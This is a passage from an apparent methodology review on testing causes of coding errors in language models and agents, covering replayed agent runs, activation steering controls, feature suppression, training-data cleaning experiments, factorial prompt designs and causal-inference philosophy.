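Jin and colleagues also attributed individual failures to the inherited state when an agent failed a later bug with inherited files but passed it with reset files. This applied to 318 of 663 failures (48%). But if an agent has an even chance of solving a bug in either condition, it will pass with reset files after half of its failures with inherited ones, by luck alone. Several runs per condition would show which failures depended on the files. The 663 failures are probably not all the relevant ones, because the success rates in the paper imply more than 900.

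### Changing the history the agent reads

To test a claim about an agent's history, the researcher has to keep the files fixed while changing what the model reads. Pakhomov and Nijkamp questioned whether attacks through service responses were really more effective. They propose this kind of experiment, run from a restored state, as a standard for published research, but would also accept an automatic method already checked against such experiments.

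They group the possible changes into four kinds, which in the invented matplotlib run could look like this:

- repair the errors, so that the agent's earlier message blames the saving code;
- keep the message but change its source, so that the wrong diagnosis seems to come from another agent;
- replace the history with harmless text of the same length, as a placebo;
- insert an error, an outdated value or a summary into a history that did not contain one.

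A model can respond differently to the same message depending on where it seems to come from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study in which models working on short maths and logic problems openly corrected a false claim more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points, when it seemed to come from a user or a tool than when it appeared in their own reasoning. An agent that sticks to a wrong diagnosis may do so partly because the diagnosis appears to be its own.

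Changing only the history, with the files left the same, measures the direct effect of what the agent reads. But a mistake often changes both the history and the files. By step 5 of the invented run, the agent has edited the display code. If the researcher corrects the diagnosis in the history but leaves that edit in place, the agent finds a change with no explanation in its history, which would not happen in an ordinary run. To measure the total effect of the diagnosis, the researcher should go back to before step 3 or correct both the history and the files.

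Few studies meet this standard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify summaries of 41 papers on agent failures. One model identified a single paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent from there, and the other identified three. These counts are rough because some summaries were too short to show whether a paper had done this.

### Checking that the restored run is the same run

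A snapshot can omit part of the original state even when every recorded detail matches. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found an example in AgentCE-Bench, a test environment for agents where tools can be set to fail at random. They saved 24 states and confirmed with a digital fingerprint that each restored copy was identical to its snapshot. To rule out variation from a language model, they used a fixed script to choose the actions.

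They then compared each restored copy with the live run continuing from the same point. Nine of the 24 copies diverged from the live run when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 diverged when tools failed 20% of the time. Both runs used the same random seed, but the copy restarted the random number sequence while the live run continued partway through it, so their tools failed at different moments. Once the researchers also saved and restored the position in the sequence, none of the 24 copies diverged.

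Two common checks would have missed the problem. Five copies of the same snapshot always matched one another because they all started from the same wrong position. The final scores also always matched the live run's, because the script retried each failed tool until it worked. A language model might respond to a failed tool by choosing a different approach, so the same fault could matter more in a real agent's run, though nobody has measured this. Researchers can detect the problem by comparing a restored run with the original run, or with one rebuilt by repeating the recorded commands. Runs rebuilt this way with the same seed matched the live run in all 24 cases.

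The replay must be more exact for some claims than for others. To find out what would have happened in one particular run if a single message had been different, the researcher needs the same tool failures at the same moments. Estimating how much the message changes the pass rate only requires tools to fail equally often in both conditions, as long as there are many continuations with different random numbers. If all 20 continuations start from the same position in the random number sequence, they may share the same unusually frequent tool failures, which would make the researcher too confident in the result.

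### The cost of the standard, and hosted models

Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet applied their standard. They outline an experiment that would run three continuations from each of 288 restored states under each of eight versions of the history, or 6,912 continuations for one full set. They estimate that it could detect a difference in success rate of about eight to ten percentage points. The experiment is too small for two other tests in the design, which compare the harm done by the agent's own errors with that done by another agent's errors or by artificial ones, to see whether it is the same to within five percentage points.

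That is too much work for a developer who wants to understand one failure, but much of the work in these experiments comes from not knowing where to look. Shen and colleagues needed 331 continuations per run to search for the decisive step and test the steps that the models had marked. A developer who already suspects one message at one step needs only two conditions, or three with a placebo. By the earlier calculation, about 16 continuations per condition are enough to detect a rise in the pass rate from 20% to 65%, and about 79 are enough for a rise from 20% to 40%.

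Hosted models make exact replay difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model the same requests with the same seed, and none of four repeated calls gave the same answer. On a system they ran themselves, all 34 repeated calls did. Four calls is a small sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed. But once one answer differs, the agent usually takes a different path, and its later calls can no longer be compared with those in the original run.

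With a hosted model, a researcher can therefore rarely find out how one particular run would have continued. They can still restore the files on their own computer, send the model either the original or the altered history, and compare pass rates over many continuations of each. As with edited prompts, they have to generate both sets of continuations afresh, over the same period.

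## Testing causes inside the model and in its training data

Editing a prompt or replaying an agent's run changes what the model reads. If the code then passes, researchers know that the text mattered, but not which of the model's internal computations led from that text to the error, or which training examples made the model prone to it. To test those causes, they have to change the model's activations while it runs, or change the training data and retrain the model.

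### Steering a model back to the right type

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. In activation steering, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at one or more layers and checks how the output changes.

Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, used this method to study wrong type annotations. An annotation records what kind of value a variable holds, such as `str` for text. Annotations are optional in Python and TypeScript, and the researchers had StarCoderBase, an open code model, fill in missing ones. They started with real programs for which the model predicted the right type. They then renamed variables, renamed types or deleted other annotations,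 adding edits one by one until the prediction was wrong. None of these edits changes what the program does. In one 70-line program, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the prediction from `dict`, Python's dictionary type, to `Repository`, a type the model made up.

Each original program and its edited version form a pair. Lucchetti and Guha recorded the activations at the last token before the missing type in both versions, and averaged the differences over all N pairs:

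steering vector = (1/N) Σ [A(original program) − A(edited program)],

where A stands for the activations at one layer. If one of the numbers averages 3.0 for the original programs and 2.2 for the edited ones, the vector has 0.8 in that position. Adding the vector to the activations for a new edited program should move them back towards those of an unedited one. No type was the right answer in more than 25 pairs, which kept the vector from simply favouring common types, and the test programs came from different source files.

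The researchers added the steering vector at five neighbouring layers and tried a random vector as a control. Without steering, the model got every test prediction wrong. The table shows the share that became right with the steering vector and with the random one, for the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the model.

| Edits behind the error | 1B, Python | 1B, TypeScript | 7B, Python | 7B, TypeScript |
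|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed types | 90% / 10% | 75% / 11% | 84% / 7% | 69% / 7% |
| Removed annotations | 48% / 20% | 41% / 31% | 49% / 11% | 39% / 18% |
| Renamed variables | 24% / 17% | 29% / 26% | 20% / 11% | 26% / 9% |

The effect on renamed types is far larger than the control's. For renamed variables in the smaller model, the gap between the effect and the control is small. In Python it is seven points, measured on 773 programs, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 11 points. In TypeScript it is three points, measured on 539 programs, and the interval includes zero.

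Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the model makes these errors because it fails to recognise that it should predict a type, and that the vector corrects this. Their explanation fits the result for renamed types, but renamed variables may cause errors in a different way. For example, the name `config` is a clue that the variable holds a dictionary. Renaming the variable removes that clue, and one vector can't restore it because such clues differ from program to program.

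A vector built from TypeScript programs corrected 85% of the renamed-type errors in Python, nearly as many as the Python vector did, so its effect doesn't depend on one language's syntax. But the edited programs in both languages contain made-up names. The average difference includes everything that sets the original programs apart from the edited ones, so the vector may partly cancel the effect of strange-looking code on the model. To check this, a researcher could build a second vector from programs that were edited in the same ways but for which the model still made the right prediction. If that vector worked equally well, the first would not be specific to the errors.

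### What a random vector rules out

Lucchetti and Guha raise an objection to their own method. A model can have backup circuits, which are parts that contribute little until something disturbs the usual computation. Adding a vector might disturb it and cause a backup circuit to produce the right type. The correction would then reveal nothing about what had gone wrong.

The random vector controls for this possibility. It corrected only 10% of the renamed-type errors in Python, so disturbance in general can't account for the 90%. This shows that the vector's direction matters, but it doesn't support Lucchetti and Guha's stronger conclusion that their vectors make "true, localized transformations" towards the right task. A well-chosen direction could also activate a backup circuit, so the steered model might reach the right type by a different route from the one it used before the edits.

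Lucchetti and Guha don't report whether the random vector they used as a control was as long as the steering vector, and a shorter one would disturb the model less. They also don't report how many random vectors they tried. One may not be enough, because random vectors can have effects of their own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one.

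Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used stricter controls on four models and seven behaviours, including flattery and refusing requests. For each of 109 steering settings, Raj compared the real steering vector with three kinds of control. The first was a set of 20 random vectors of the same length. The second was a set of 20 vectors built from the same examples as the real one, but with the two sides of each pair swapped at random. The third was a set of random vectors scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. The real vectors moved the probability of the targeted answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while the effects of all three kinds of control averaged close to zero.

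Even these comparisons have limits. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) reports that random directions are nearly all at right angles to the real vector, so they differ from it in almost every respect. Vectors made by random swapping can be too similar to the real one, since many still point largely the same way. In the paper's sample, every swapped vector with an effect above the real vector's average was closely aligned with the real vector.

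A vector built for a different task is often a more informative control. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave two models prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. They shuffled the answers among the examples, so that "dog" might be paired with the Spanish word for "cat", and used a steering vector to restore the task. For comparison, they copied in the activations from a correctly ordered prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one.

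In Llama, the vector for the right task had 82% of the yardstick's effect, and other vectors of the same length had at most 9%. In Qwen, the right vector had 54% and a random one 18%, but a vector for a different task had at least 61%. Someone who compared the Qwen vector only with a random one would have wrongly concluded that it was specific to its task. For type prediction, the equivalent control would be a vector built for another coding task, such as filling in a function's name.

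### Right answers by an unnatural route

Shih and colleagues also tested whether successful steering recreates the model's normal state during the task, and in these two cases it did not. Their steering vectors were 77 times as long as the natural difference between correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When the researchers shrank the vectors to the natural size, less than 2% of the yardstick's effect remained. Copying in the activations from a correct prompt at just the one layer also had almost no effect. The researchers had picked settings where steering worked well, so the results don't show how common this mismatch is.

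Lucchetti and Guha's vector is less open to this criticism because they added the average difference without multiplying it. Adding it at five layers in a row lets it build up, but adding it at a single layer worked about as well for renamed types in TypeScript.

More generally, an edit can put the model into a state that no ordinary text produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common methods do this, including ones that add an average difference. The change is harmless if later layers ignore it, but misleading if it activates a pathway that ordinary text never activates and that pathway happens to give the expected answer.

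To study such cases, Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test sentence, so the models behaved as before. The researchers then used an algorithm to search for edits that would make a model switch between "he" and "she". For most kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful edits relied mainly on the planted pathway. Measuring how far an edit pushed the activations from their normal range did not reliably distinguish these edits from genuine successes.

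The problem looks much rarer in unmodified models. Liu and Chen found signs of it in at most 0.8% of successful edits to the GPT-2 and Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, it appeared in about 30% of successful edits of one restricted kind on a grammar task. The true shares may be higher, because their check can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range. None of their tasks involved code.

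Researchers can get better evidence by checking what the model does next with the altered activations. Shih and colleagues trained a code model to follow a series of moves in a puzzle and write down the position after each one. They then changed the activations at the token for the current position to represent a different position, without changing the written token. The model's next position followed from the altered one 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits. When they also changed the next move, the model's next position changed to match, which would not happen if the vector just made one answer more likely.

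The anagram error allows a similar check. Suppose a steering vector makes the model compare sets of letters instead of letter counts. If the vector changes how the model interprets "same characters", the steered model should also say that "ad" and "dad" match when asked directly. It should still count letters when the prompt explicitly asks for an anagram test. If it uses sets there too, the vector probably just makes the model more likely to write code that uses sets.

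### Suppressing a single feature

A steering vector changes thousands of numbers at once. Some researchers look for smaller units called features, which are patterns of activation that each seem to represent one concept. To find these features, they train a second, simpler network to break the model's activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time.

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced which features in the small model Gemma-2-2B contributed to each line of code it wrote. Most of the study is observational. A classifier used the size and shape of the resulting networks of features to predict which lines were wrong. For Python, it scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while measures of the model's confidence scored about 0.51.

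Part of this success may come from a confounder, the line's position in the program. GPT-4o labelled the lines, with instructions to mark every line after the first violation of the task as wrong, so later lines are more likely to be labelled wrong. One of the classifier's inputs is the total number of active features, which probably grows as the text gets longer and so could indicate a line's position.

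He and colleagues then intervened on one error the model made while writing a binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range to look in. The model wrote `high = mid` instead of `high = mid - 1`, a mistake that can make the search run forever. The researchers traced the line to one feature, which they interpreted as "greedy matching". When they set that feature to zero, the model wrote the correct line.

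They present this as a proof of concept for debugging a model from the inside, and mention other successes from boosting features. But they report no control feature, no repeated runs and no count of failed attempts. If the unedited model writes the same wrong line every time, the changed output shows that the feature influenced this line, but not that suppressing other features would have had a different effect. The model may have been almost undecided between ending the line after `mid` and adding `- 1`, in which case suppressing any of dozens of features could have changed its choice. Suppressing 20 other features that were equally active on that line would show how likely this is.

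The feature's name is a separate hypothesis to test. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that features chosen by a new labelling method steer a model far better than features chosen by the labels in common use, so a plausible label can be a poor guide to a feature's effect. If this feature represents greedy matching, boosting it in correct binary searches should bring the error back. Suppressing it should correct similar errors in other programs and leave unrelated code unchanged.

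In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) tested a feature on many programs, using the base version of the same model. They looked for features that were active more often before correct solutions to short Python problems than before incorrect ones. Boosting the best of these repaired 4.04% of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. The model had solved 29.9% of the problems, so this amounts to about three repairs and four breakages per 100 programs. Lucchetti and Guha's tests included only wrong predictions, so they could not have revealed such breakages.

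In a second experiment, Tahimic and Cheng altered the model's parameters so that it could no longer use the feature. This broke 83.6% of the previously correct programs, compared with 19.0% for a control feature unrelated to correctness. The broken programs had often shrunk to comments or to nothing, so the model seems to need the feature to write code at all. The gap is therefore not strong evidence that the feature matters specifically for correctness. The control was also a single feature from the first few layers, whereas the tested feature came from the middle of the model, so the two may differ in other ways.

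### Removing flawed code from the training data

Activations can show how a model arrives at an error, but the model's tendencies come from training. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing flawed examples from training data. They fine-tuned an existing model, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, by continuing its training on 4,413,130 Python functions with descriptions, taken from public code. Semgrep, an automatic analyser, flagged 219,723 of the functions as low quality, using 686 rules, and another 37,253 as breaking Python's syntax. The researchers removed both groups and fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining 4,156,154. Each fine-tuned model then wrote functions for the same 551,641 descriptions.

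| | Fine-tuned on all functions | Fine-tuned on the cleaned set |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality functions | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with syntax errors | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 51% | 50% |

One description asked for a hash (a short code computed from some data). The first model used the insecure method MD5, and the second used the safer SHA-256. The reported odds ratio of 6.37 implies that about 24,000 functions went from low quality to clean and about 3,800 went the other way. This is good evidence that flawed examples in fine-tuning make a model write more flawed code.

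However, most of these flaws would not make a program fail its tests. Based on the paper's totals and percentages, cleaning appears to have had very different effects on different kinds of problem.

| Kind of problem | Example | Change in number |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Opening a file without stating its text encoding | −75% |
| Maintainability | An if-statement whose two branches do the same thing | −71% |
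| Security | Using MD5 | −45% |
| Correctness | Changing a list while looping over it | −32% |

The correctness problems are the closest to the coding errors in the earlier sections, and they fell least. The share of HumanEval problems solved hardly changed. Syntax errors fell by 0.45 points, or about 6% of the total. The researchers removed every training example in which Semgrep found a syntax error, so most of the model's syntax errors must have some other source.

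### Controls for a training experiment

Even the small drop in syntax errors may not come from the cleaning. The model fine-tuned on the cleaned set also trained on about 18% more functions. Improta and colleagues saved each model at five points during training and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. For the full set, that was the version from 80% of the way through, after about 3.5 million functions. For the cleaned set, which was about 6% smaller, it was the final version, after nearly 4.2 million. Fine-tuning on the full set had cut syntax errors from 15.45% to 7.13%, so some extra training could plausibly lower them a little further.

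The researchers trained one model on each set and report no repeated runs. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. Half a million test functions make each model's error rate very precise, but they don't show how much the rate would vary between training runs. Chance in training probably can't explain a drop from 5.85% to 2.16%, but it could easily explain a drop of 0.45 points.

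They also report no placebo, such as a model trained after removing 256,976 functions at random. That would have controlled for the size of the training set, but not for its content. Every function that Semgrep flagged for a web request without a time limit contains a web request, so removing those functions also leaves the model with fewer examples of web requests. If the model then writes fewer requests, it will get fewer flags without having learned to set a time limit. A placebo that removes clean functions using the same libraries would control for this. Replacing each flawed function with a corrected copy would be better still, because it keeps both the size and the topics of the training set the same.

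Another weakness is that Semgrep both filtered the training data and scored the results. Two of the researchers checked 400 of its flags and found that 97.75% were real problems, but checking flags doesn't reveal the problems that Semgrep misses. Any flaws that its rules don't recognise remained in the cleaned data, and the second model may have learned to write those instead. Filtering with half of the rules and scoring with the other half would show whether the improvement extends to problems that nobody filtered out.

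Fine-tuning is also only the last part of a model's training. DeepSeek-Coder had already been trained on 2 trillion tokens, and 7.09% of the functions it generated before any fine-tuning were low quality. The experiment therefore shows that later examples can strengthen or weaken a tendency the model already had, but it doesn't show which data created that tendency. A model much larger than 1.3 billion parameters might respond differently to the same examples.

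Better controls would be practical at this scale. Each training run took about 48 hours on three consumer graphics cards, so five runs each on the full set, the cleaned set and a randomly reduced set would take about 30 days on the same machine. Repeating the original training on 2 trillion tokens would take far more computation.

### Why outsiders can't run these tests on closed models

Steering a model requires access to its activations, and a training experiment also requires the training data and details of the training procedure. The companies behind most of the leading models release none of these. Improta and colleagues point out that researchers studying commercial tools such as GitHub Copilot can count the flaws in the code but can't relate them to the model's training data.

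Anyone can download and steer DeepSeek-Coder, but its developers have not released its original training data, so Improta and colleagues could not investigate where its 7.09% came from. StarCoder's developers did release theirs, so it is one of the few code models on which outsiders could test causes both inside the model and in its training data. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers on training data and code quality and found that few studies isolate one property of the data while keeping the model and the way it generates code the same.

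This matters for any claim that a model learned its mistake. Chen and colleagues, for example, suspected "incorrect trained knowledge" when GPT-4 or Gemini misused Python's `split`. Finding Java code in the training data would not show that it caused the error. Someone would have to train the same model with and without the Java examples, keep the amount of other code the same, and compare how often the error occurs. Only OpenAI could run this test on GPT-4.

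Outsiders can sometimes run an insertion test, because some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own examples. Improta and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on open models, where fine-tuning on a larger share of insecure functions led to more insecure code. To test the `split` error, a researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model on extra Java functions that use `split` and another copy on Java functions that don't. If the Python error became more common only in the first copy, Java functions that use `split` would be a possible cause, though they may not have caused the error in the original model.

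## Joint causes, repairs that bypass the cause, and results that do not carry over

A removal test can miss a real cause, even with placebos, repeated runs and a plan written in advance, when a prompt has two faults and either one is enough to make the model fail. Suppose a researcher tests four versions of a prompt, with ambiguous wording (A), missing input-output examples (B), both or neither, and measures how often the code fails for each.

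| | Examples included | Examples missing |
|---|---|---|
| Clear wording | 15% | 85% |
| Ambiguous wording | 80% | 90% |

For the prompt with both faults, clarifying the wording alone lowers the failure rate by only five points and adding examples alone lowers it by ten, but making both edits lowers it by 75. Someone who tried one edit at a time could easily conclude that neither fault mattered. By the earlier formula, reliably detecting the five-point drop would take about 680 programs per prompt, while a handful would be enough to reveal the 75-point drop.

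This table shows a factorial design, which tests every combination of the factors. The design lets the researcher calculate the interaction, which is the combined effect minus the sum of the separate effects. Compared with the faultless prompt, ambiguous wording alone raises the failure rate by 65 points and missing examples alone raise it by 70. The separate effects sum to 135 points, but the two faults together raise the rate by only 75, so the interaction is −60 points.

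### Dividing the blame

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the 75 points between the two faults. The researcher adds the faults to the faultless prompt one at a time, notes how much each one raises the failure rate, and averages each fault's increase over both orders.

| Order | Increase from A | Increase from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 65 | 10 |
| B, then A | 5 | 70 |
| Average | 35 | 40 |

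The shares always add up to the total, which is 75 points here, but no single repair in this example lowers the failure rate by 35 points. Clearing up the wording lowers it by 65 points if the prompt has examples and by 5 if it doesn't, so 35 is the average reduction when half of the prompts lack examples. If 80% of real prompts lacked them, the average reduction would be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 65 = 17 points.

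Other errors need both faults. Suppose the failure rate is 90% with both faults and 15% with one or neither. Removing either fault lowers the rate by 75 points, so the two single-edit effects add up to 150 points, twice the effect of removing both. This may be why some programs in Chen and colleagues' study had more than one verified reason.

The Shapley value corrects the double counting by giving each fault 37.5 points. This is almost the same split as in the first example, although that example needed two edits and here one is enough. Because the shares alone don't distinguish the two cases, a developer deciding what to fix also needs the four failure rates.

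Shah checked the Shapley calculation on a simulated process whose outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step about zero. The estimates add up to 0.909, and the exact total is 0.91. That total implies that each of the two relevant steps went wrong 30% of the time when redrawn (1 − 0.3² = 0.91). The exact share of each is half the total, or 0.455.

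The number of combinations doubles with each added factor, reaching 1,024 with ten factors. Shah therefore samples some of the possible orders at random, so the shares are estimates with their own margins of error.

When a study tests two changes, leaving out one combination can make the cause of the errors unclear. Akli and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 the HumanEval problems with vaguer descriptions. Its pass rate was 95.7% on the originals, 96.3% when only the description was vaguer, and 89.0% when the function also had a less informative name. The less informative name may lower the pass rate by itself, or only when the description is also vague. Akli and colleagues write that the two changes contribute independently, but they don't report results for a less informative name with the original description, which would distinguish these explanations.

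### A factorial experiment on prompts

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested all 27 combinations of three kinds of instruction that often appear together in company software:

- output format: none, JSON or XML (two formats that other programs can read);
- role: none, a developer, or a senior developer with 15 years of experience;
- urgency: none, a request to be thorough, or an emergency with jobs at stake.

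Five OpenAI models attempted the 164 HumanEval+ problems once under each combination of role, urgency and output format, producing 22,140 results. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems with no added instructions and 79.3% when the prompt added only a request for JSON. But it did worse with JSON (75.4%) than with no required format (78.1%) when the results were averaged over all roles and levels of urgency, so whether JSON seemed to help or harm depended on the rest of the prompt.

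For each combination of three additions, Jadhav and colleagues forecast the pass rate by adding the three separate effects to the baseline. GPT-4o-mini fell short of the forecast in all eight cases, by an average of 7.6 points. The gap was largest when JSON, the senior role and the request to be thorough were combined, with a forecast of 85.4% and a result of 73.2%. That result is almost the same as the baseline, so combining the instructions mostly cancelled their separate gains.

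Jadhav and colleagues conclude that testing instructions separately can't predict how they work together. The eight shortfalls are weaker evidence than they look, however, because every forecast uses the same baseline run:

forecast = format alone + role alone + urgency alone − 2 × baseline.

If the baseline was 3.8 points too low by chance, a difference of only about six problems, all eight forecasts would be 7.6 points too high. Pass rates at temperature zero usually vary less than that between runs, so chance probably explains part of the average shortfall but not all of it. The researchers' significance tests don't resolve this because they compare selected pairs of prompts and don't test the interaction itself.

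Gains can also add up only so far. For GPT-4o, two of the forecasts were 94.5%, higher than any of the five models scored under any combination. A model can fall short of such a forecast simply because it has few problems left to solve.

### Repairs that bypass the cause

The fifth model, o3-mini, solved 59.8% of the problems with no added instructions. Requesting a particular format, assigning a role and expressing urgency each raised this by 20 to 30 percentage points. It seems unlikely that the model had been failing because it lacked a role. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that format requests complement the model's hidden reasoning, but this doesn't explain why a role or urgency also helped. Perhaps their software couldn't extract the code from some answers to the bare prompt, and almost any addition avoided that problem. They could check this because they recorded how the software extracted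 each program.

An edit can repair an error without removing its cause, just as aspirin relieves a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. Comparing the edit with a placebo edit shows whether its content matters, but not whether it removed the cause, because the content could have helped for other reasons.

To test whether an edit works by counteracting the suspected factor, the researcher can apply the edit to tasks with and without that factor and compare the gains. Suppose the factor is ambiguous wording, and the edit that seemed to fix it is the hint "Check your code against the examples". The researcher writes an ambiguous and a clear version of each task, then runs the model on each version with and without the hint.

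| | Pass rate without the hint | Pass rate with the hint | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous version | 40% | 65% | 25 points |
| Clear version | 60% | 84% | 24 points |

Without the hint, the pass rates of the ambiguous and clear versions differ by 20 points, which is evidence that ambiguity caused the failures. The hint's success is not evidence of this, because the hint helps both versions about equally. If it had raised the clear version's pass rate only from 60% to 62%, it would probably have worked mainly by resolving the ambiguity.

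*On the Interpretation of do(x)* (Pearl, 2019) describes a related check. If an intervention has a larger effect than the suspected factor can account for, the excess must come from side effects. Here the ambiguity causes a loss of 20 points and the hint produces a gain of 25, so at least five of the points gained must come from something other than resolving the ambiguity.

Comparing gains can mislead when one group of tasks has little room to improve. Suppose a general hint doubles the odds of passing on every task. It raises a pass rate of 50% to 67%, but one of 90% only to 95%. If the ambiguous tasks started at 50% and the clear ones at 90%, the gains of 17 and 5 points would make the hint seem to address ambiguity specifically. Choosing tasks with similar starting pass rates avoids this, as does comparing odds ratios.

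Researchers can also use failures with other diagnoses as the comparison group. Chen and colleagues could have added "You must consider all possible cases" to questions whose failures they had blamed on misleading names. If adding the sentence had fixed those failures as often as it fixed the supposed edge-case errors, the fixes would not have supported the edge-case diagnosis.

### Whether "weak reasoning" can be a cause

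Some explanations of coding errors, such as "weak reasoning" or "missing knowledge", refer to things that a researcher could not remove from a prompt. Statisticians and philosophers have long disagreed about whether such things can be causes.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, argues that something can be a cause only if it could, in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. He compares three explanations of why a student did well in an exam. "Because she was coached by her teacher" describes a treatment, since she could have gone without coaching. "Because she is a woman" describes an attribute, and for Holland it means only that women do better than men on average. "Because she studied" is a difficult case because studying is voluntary. An experimenter might be able to prevent her from studying, but the explanation would then be more like the one about coaching.

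By this standard, "the model failed because the prompt had no examples" is a causal claim, but "the model failed because it is weak at reasoning" is not. Comparing the model with one that reasons better would not isolate the effect of reasoning ability, because the two also differ in training data, size and much else.

Woodward also ties causes to interventions, but he doesn't require that anyone can carry them out. His example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the moon's gravity causes the tides. There may be no physical way to change the moon's pull without also disturbing the tides by another route, but the claim still makes sense because we can use Newton's theory to predict what would happen if the pull changed. The claim "being a raven causes blackness" is more doubtful, because it is unclear what it would mean to turn a raven into a lizard or a kitten. Those who find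 it unclear would replace it with a claim about the genes and chemical pathways that produce the colour.

Pearl rejects the restriction in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), a response to the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman. They argue that "the effect of obesity on mortality" is not well defined, because diet and exercise might bring someone to the same weight but change their risk of death by different amounts. Pearl replies that these differences are side effects of diet and exercise, and that obesity has its own effect however a person became obese. He compares obesity to the air pressure in a tyre. Nobody can change the pressure without changing the volume, temperature or amount of air, but it still makes sense to say that pressure affects how bumpy the ride is.

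Pearl also argues that such claims are testable indirectly. In his simplest model, an intervention affects the outcome only through the factor that nobody can change directly, and

effect of the intervention = its effect on the factor × the factor's effect on the outcome.

Suppose a researcher measures reasoning with a set of logic puzzles. Letting the model reason longer raises its puzzle score by ten points and its pass rate on code by six. Extra training on mathematical proofs also raises the puzzle score by ten points. If both interventions work only through reasoning, the training should also raise the pass rate by about six points. If the pass rate rises by only one point, at least one of the interventions has side effects, or the puzzle score combines several abilities that affect code to different degrees.

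Pearl's reply is convincing for air pressure, which has an agreed measure and a theory connecting it to other quantities. "Reasoning" in a language model has no comparable theory yet, so Hernán and Taubman's objection is stronger here. Two ways of improving a model's reasoning could have very different effects on its code, and a researcher who writes "weak reasoning" hasn't specified which one they mean.

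The most useful response is to split the vague claim into several testable ones. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of the Manipulability Theory in Clarifying Causal Claims*, Woodward does this for the claim that being female causes discrimination in hiring. The claim could be about the effect of changing an applicant's sex, changing what the employer believes the applicant's sex to be, or changing the laws and customs that permit biased hiring. Each change would be a different experiment, with possibly different results. Holland considers only the version about laws and customs correct, while Woodward accepts it as one of several.

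Explanations of coding errors can be split up in the same way.

| More specific claim | Change to make | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The model stopped reasoning too soon | Let the same model reason for longer | The predicted error becomes rarer |
| It chose the wrong method | Name the right method, without giving any code | It writes correct code |
| It lacked a fact or failed to use it | State the fact in some runs and an unrelated fact in others | Only the relevant fact helps |

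For the last claim, asking the model about the fact in a separate conversation can help distinguish the two possibilities. If the model answers correctly but still makes the error in its code, it had probably learned the fact but didn't use it. All three changes can also fix an error without addressing its real cause, so they need the comparison described above. For instance, naming the right method might help just as much when an ambiguous phrase caused the error.

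### When the model, prompt or benchmark changes

A cause that passes all these tests has done so only for the models, prompts and tasks studied. Akli and colleagues found that removing one constraint from the prompt lowered scores by an average of 11.8 points on HumanEval but only 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. Yang and colleagues found that ambiguous wording also reduced GPT-4's performance much more on one set of tasks than on the other.

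Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested the same prompt changes on an older and a newer model from each of three families. Every model attempted 195 Python tasks three times with each prompt. Based on the published counts, adding two examples or asking the model to think step by step changed the average number of tasks solved as follows.

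| Model | Add two examples | Ask for step-by-step thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +8.3 | −1.0 |
| GPT-4o | +2.3 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | −4.0 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.7 | −1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | +7.3 | +6.7 |
| Mistral-Large | +9.3 | −3.0 |

Asking for step-by-step thinking helped Mistral-7B but harmed Mistral-Large, the clearest reversal in the table. But Mistral-Large, with 123 billion parameters, is much larger as well as newer. Adding examples gained 4.2 tasks on average across all six models, but individual results ranged from a loss of 4 to a gain of 9.3. Holland notes that when effects vary widely, the average may be irrelevant to the case someone cares about.

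Rudyk and colleagues conclude that newer GPT models benefit less from such additions, but the study they partly replicated casts doubt on this. That study tested GPT-4o on the same tasks, with the same prompts for these techniques, and found that adding examples raised the model's pass rate by 3.9 points, from 47.7% to 51.6%. In the replication, the gain was only 1.3 points, from 42.3% to 43.6%. GPT-3.5 gained 4.3 points in the replication, so the apparent decline between the two models almost disappears if the original GPT-4o result is used. The two studies accessed GPT-4o through different services and may have extracted the code differently. Such details can apparently change an effect as much as a new model does.

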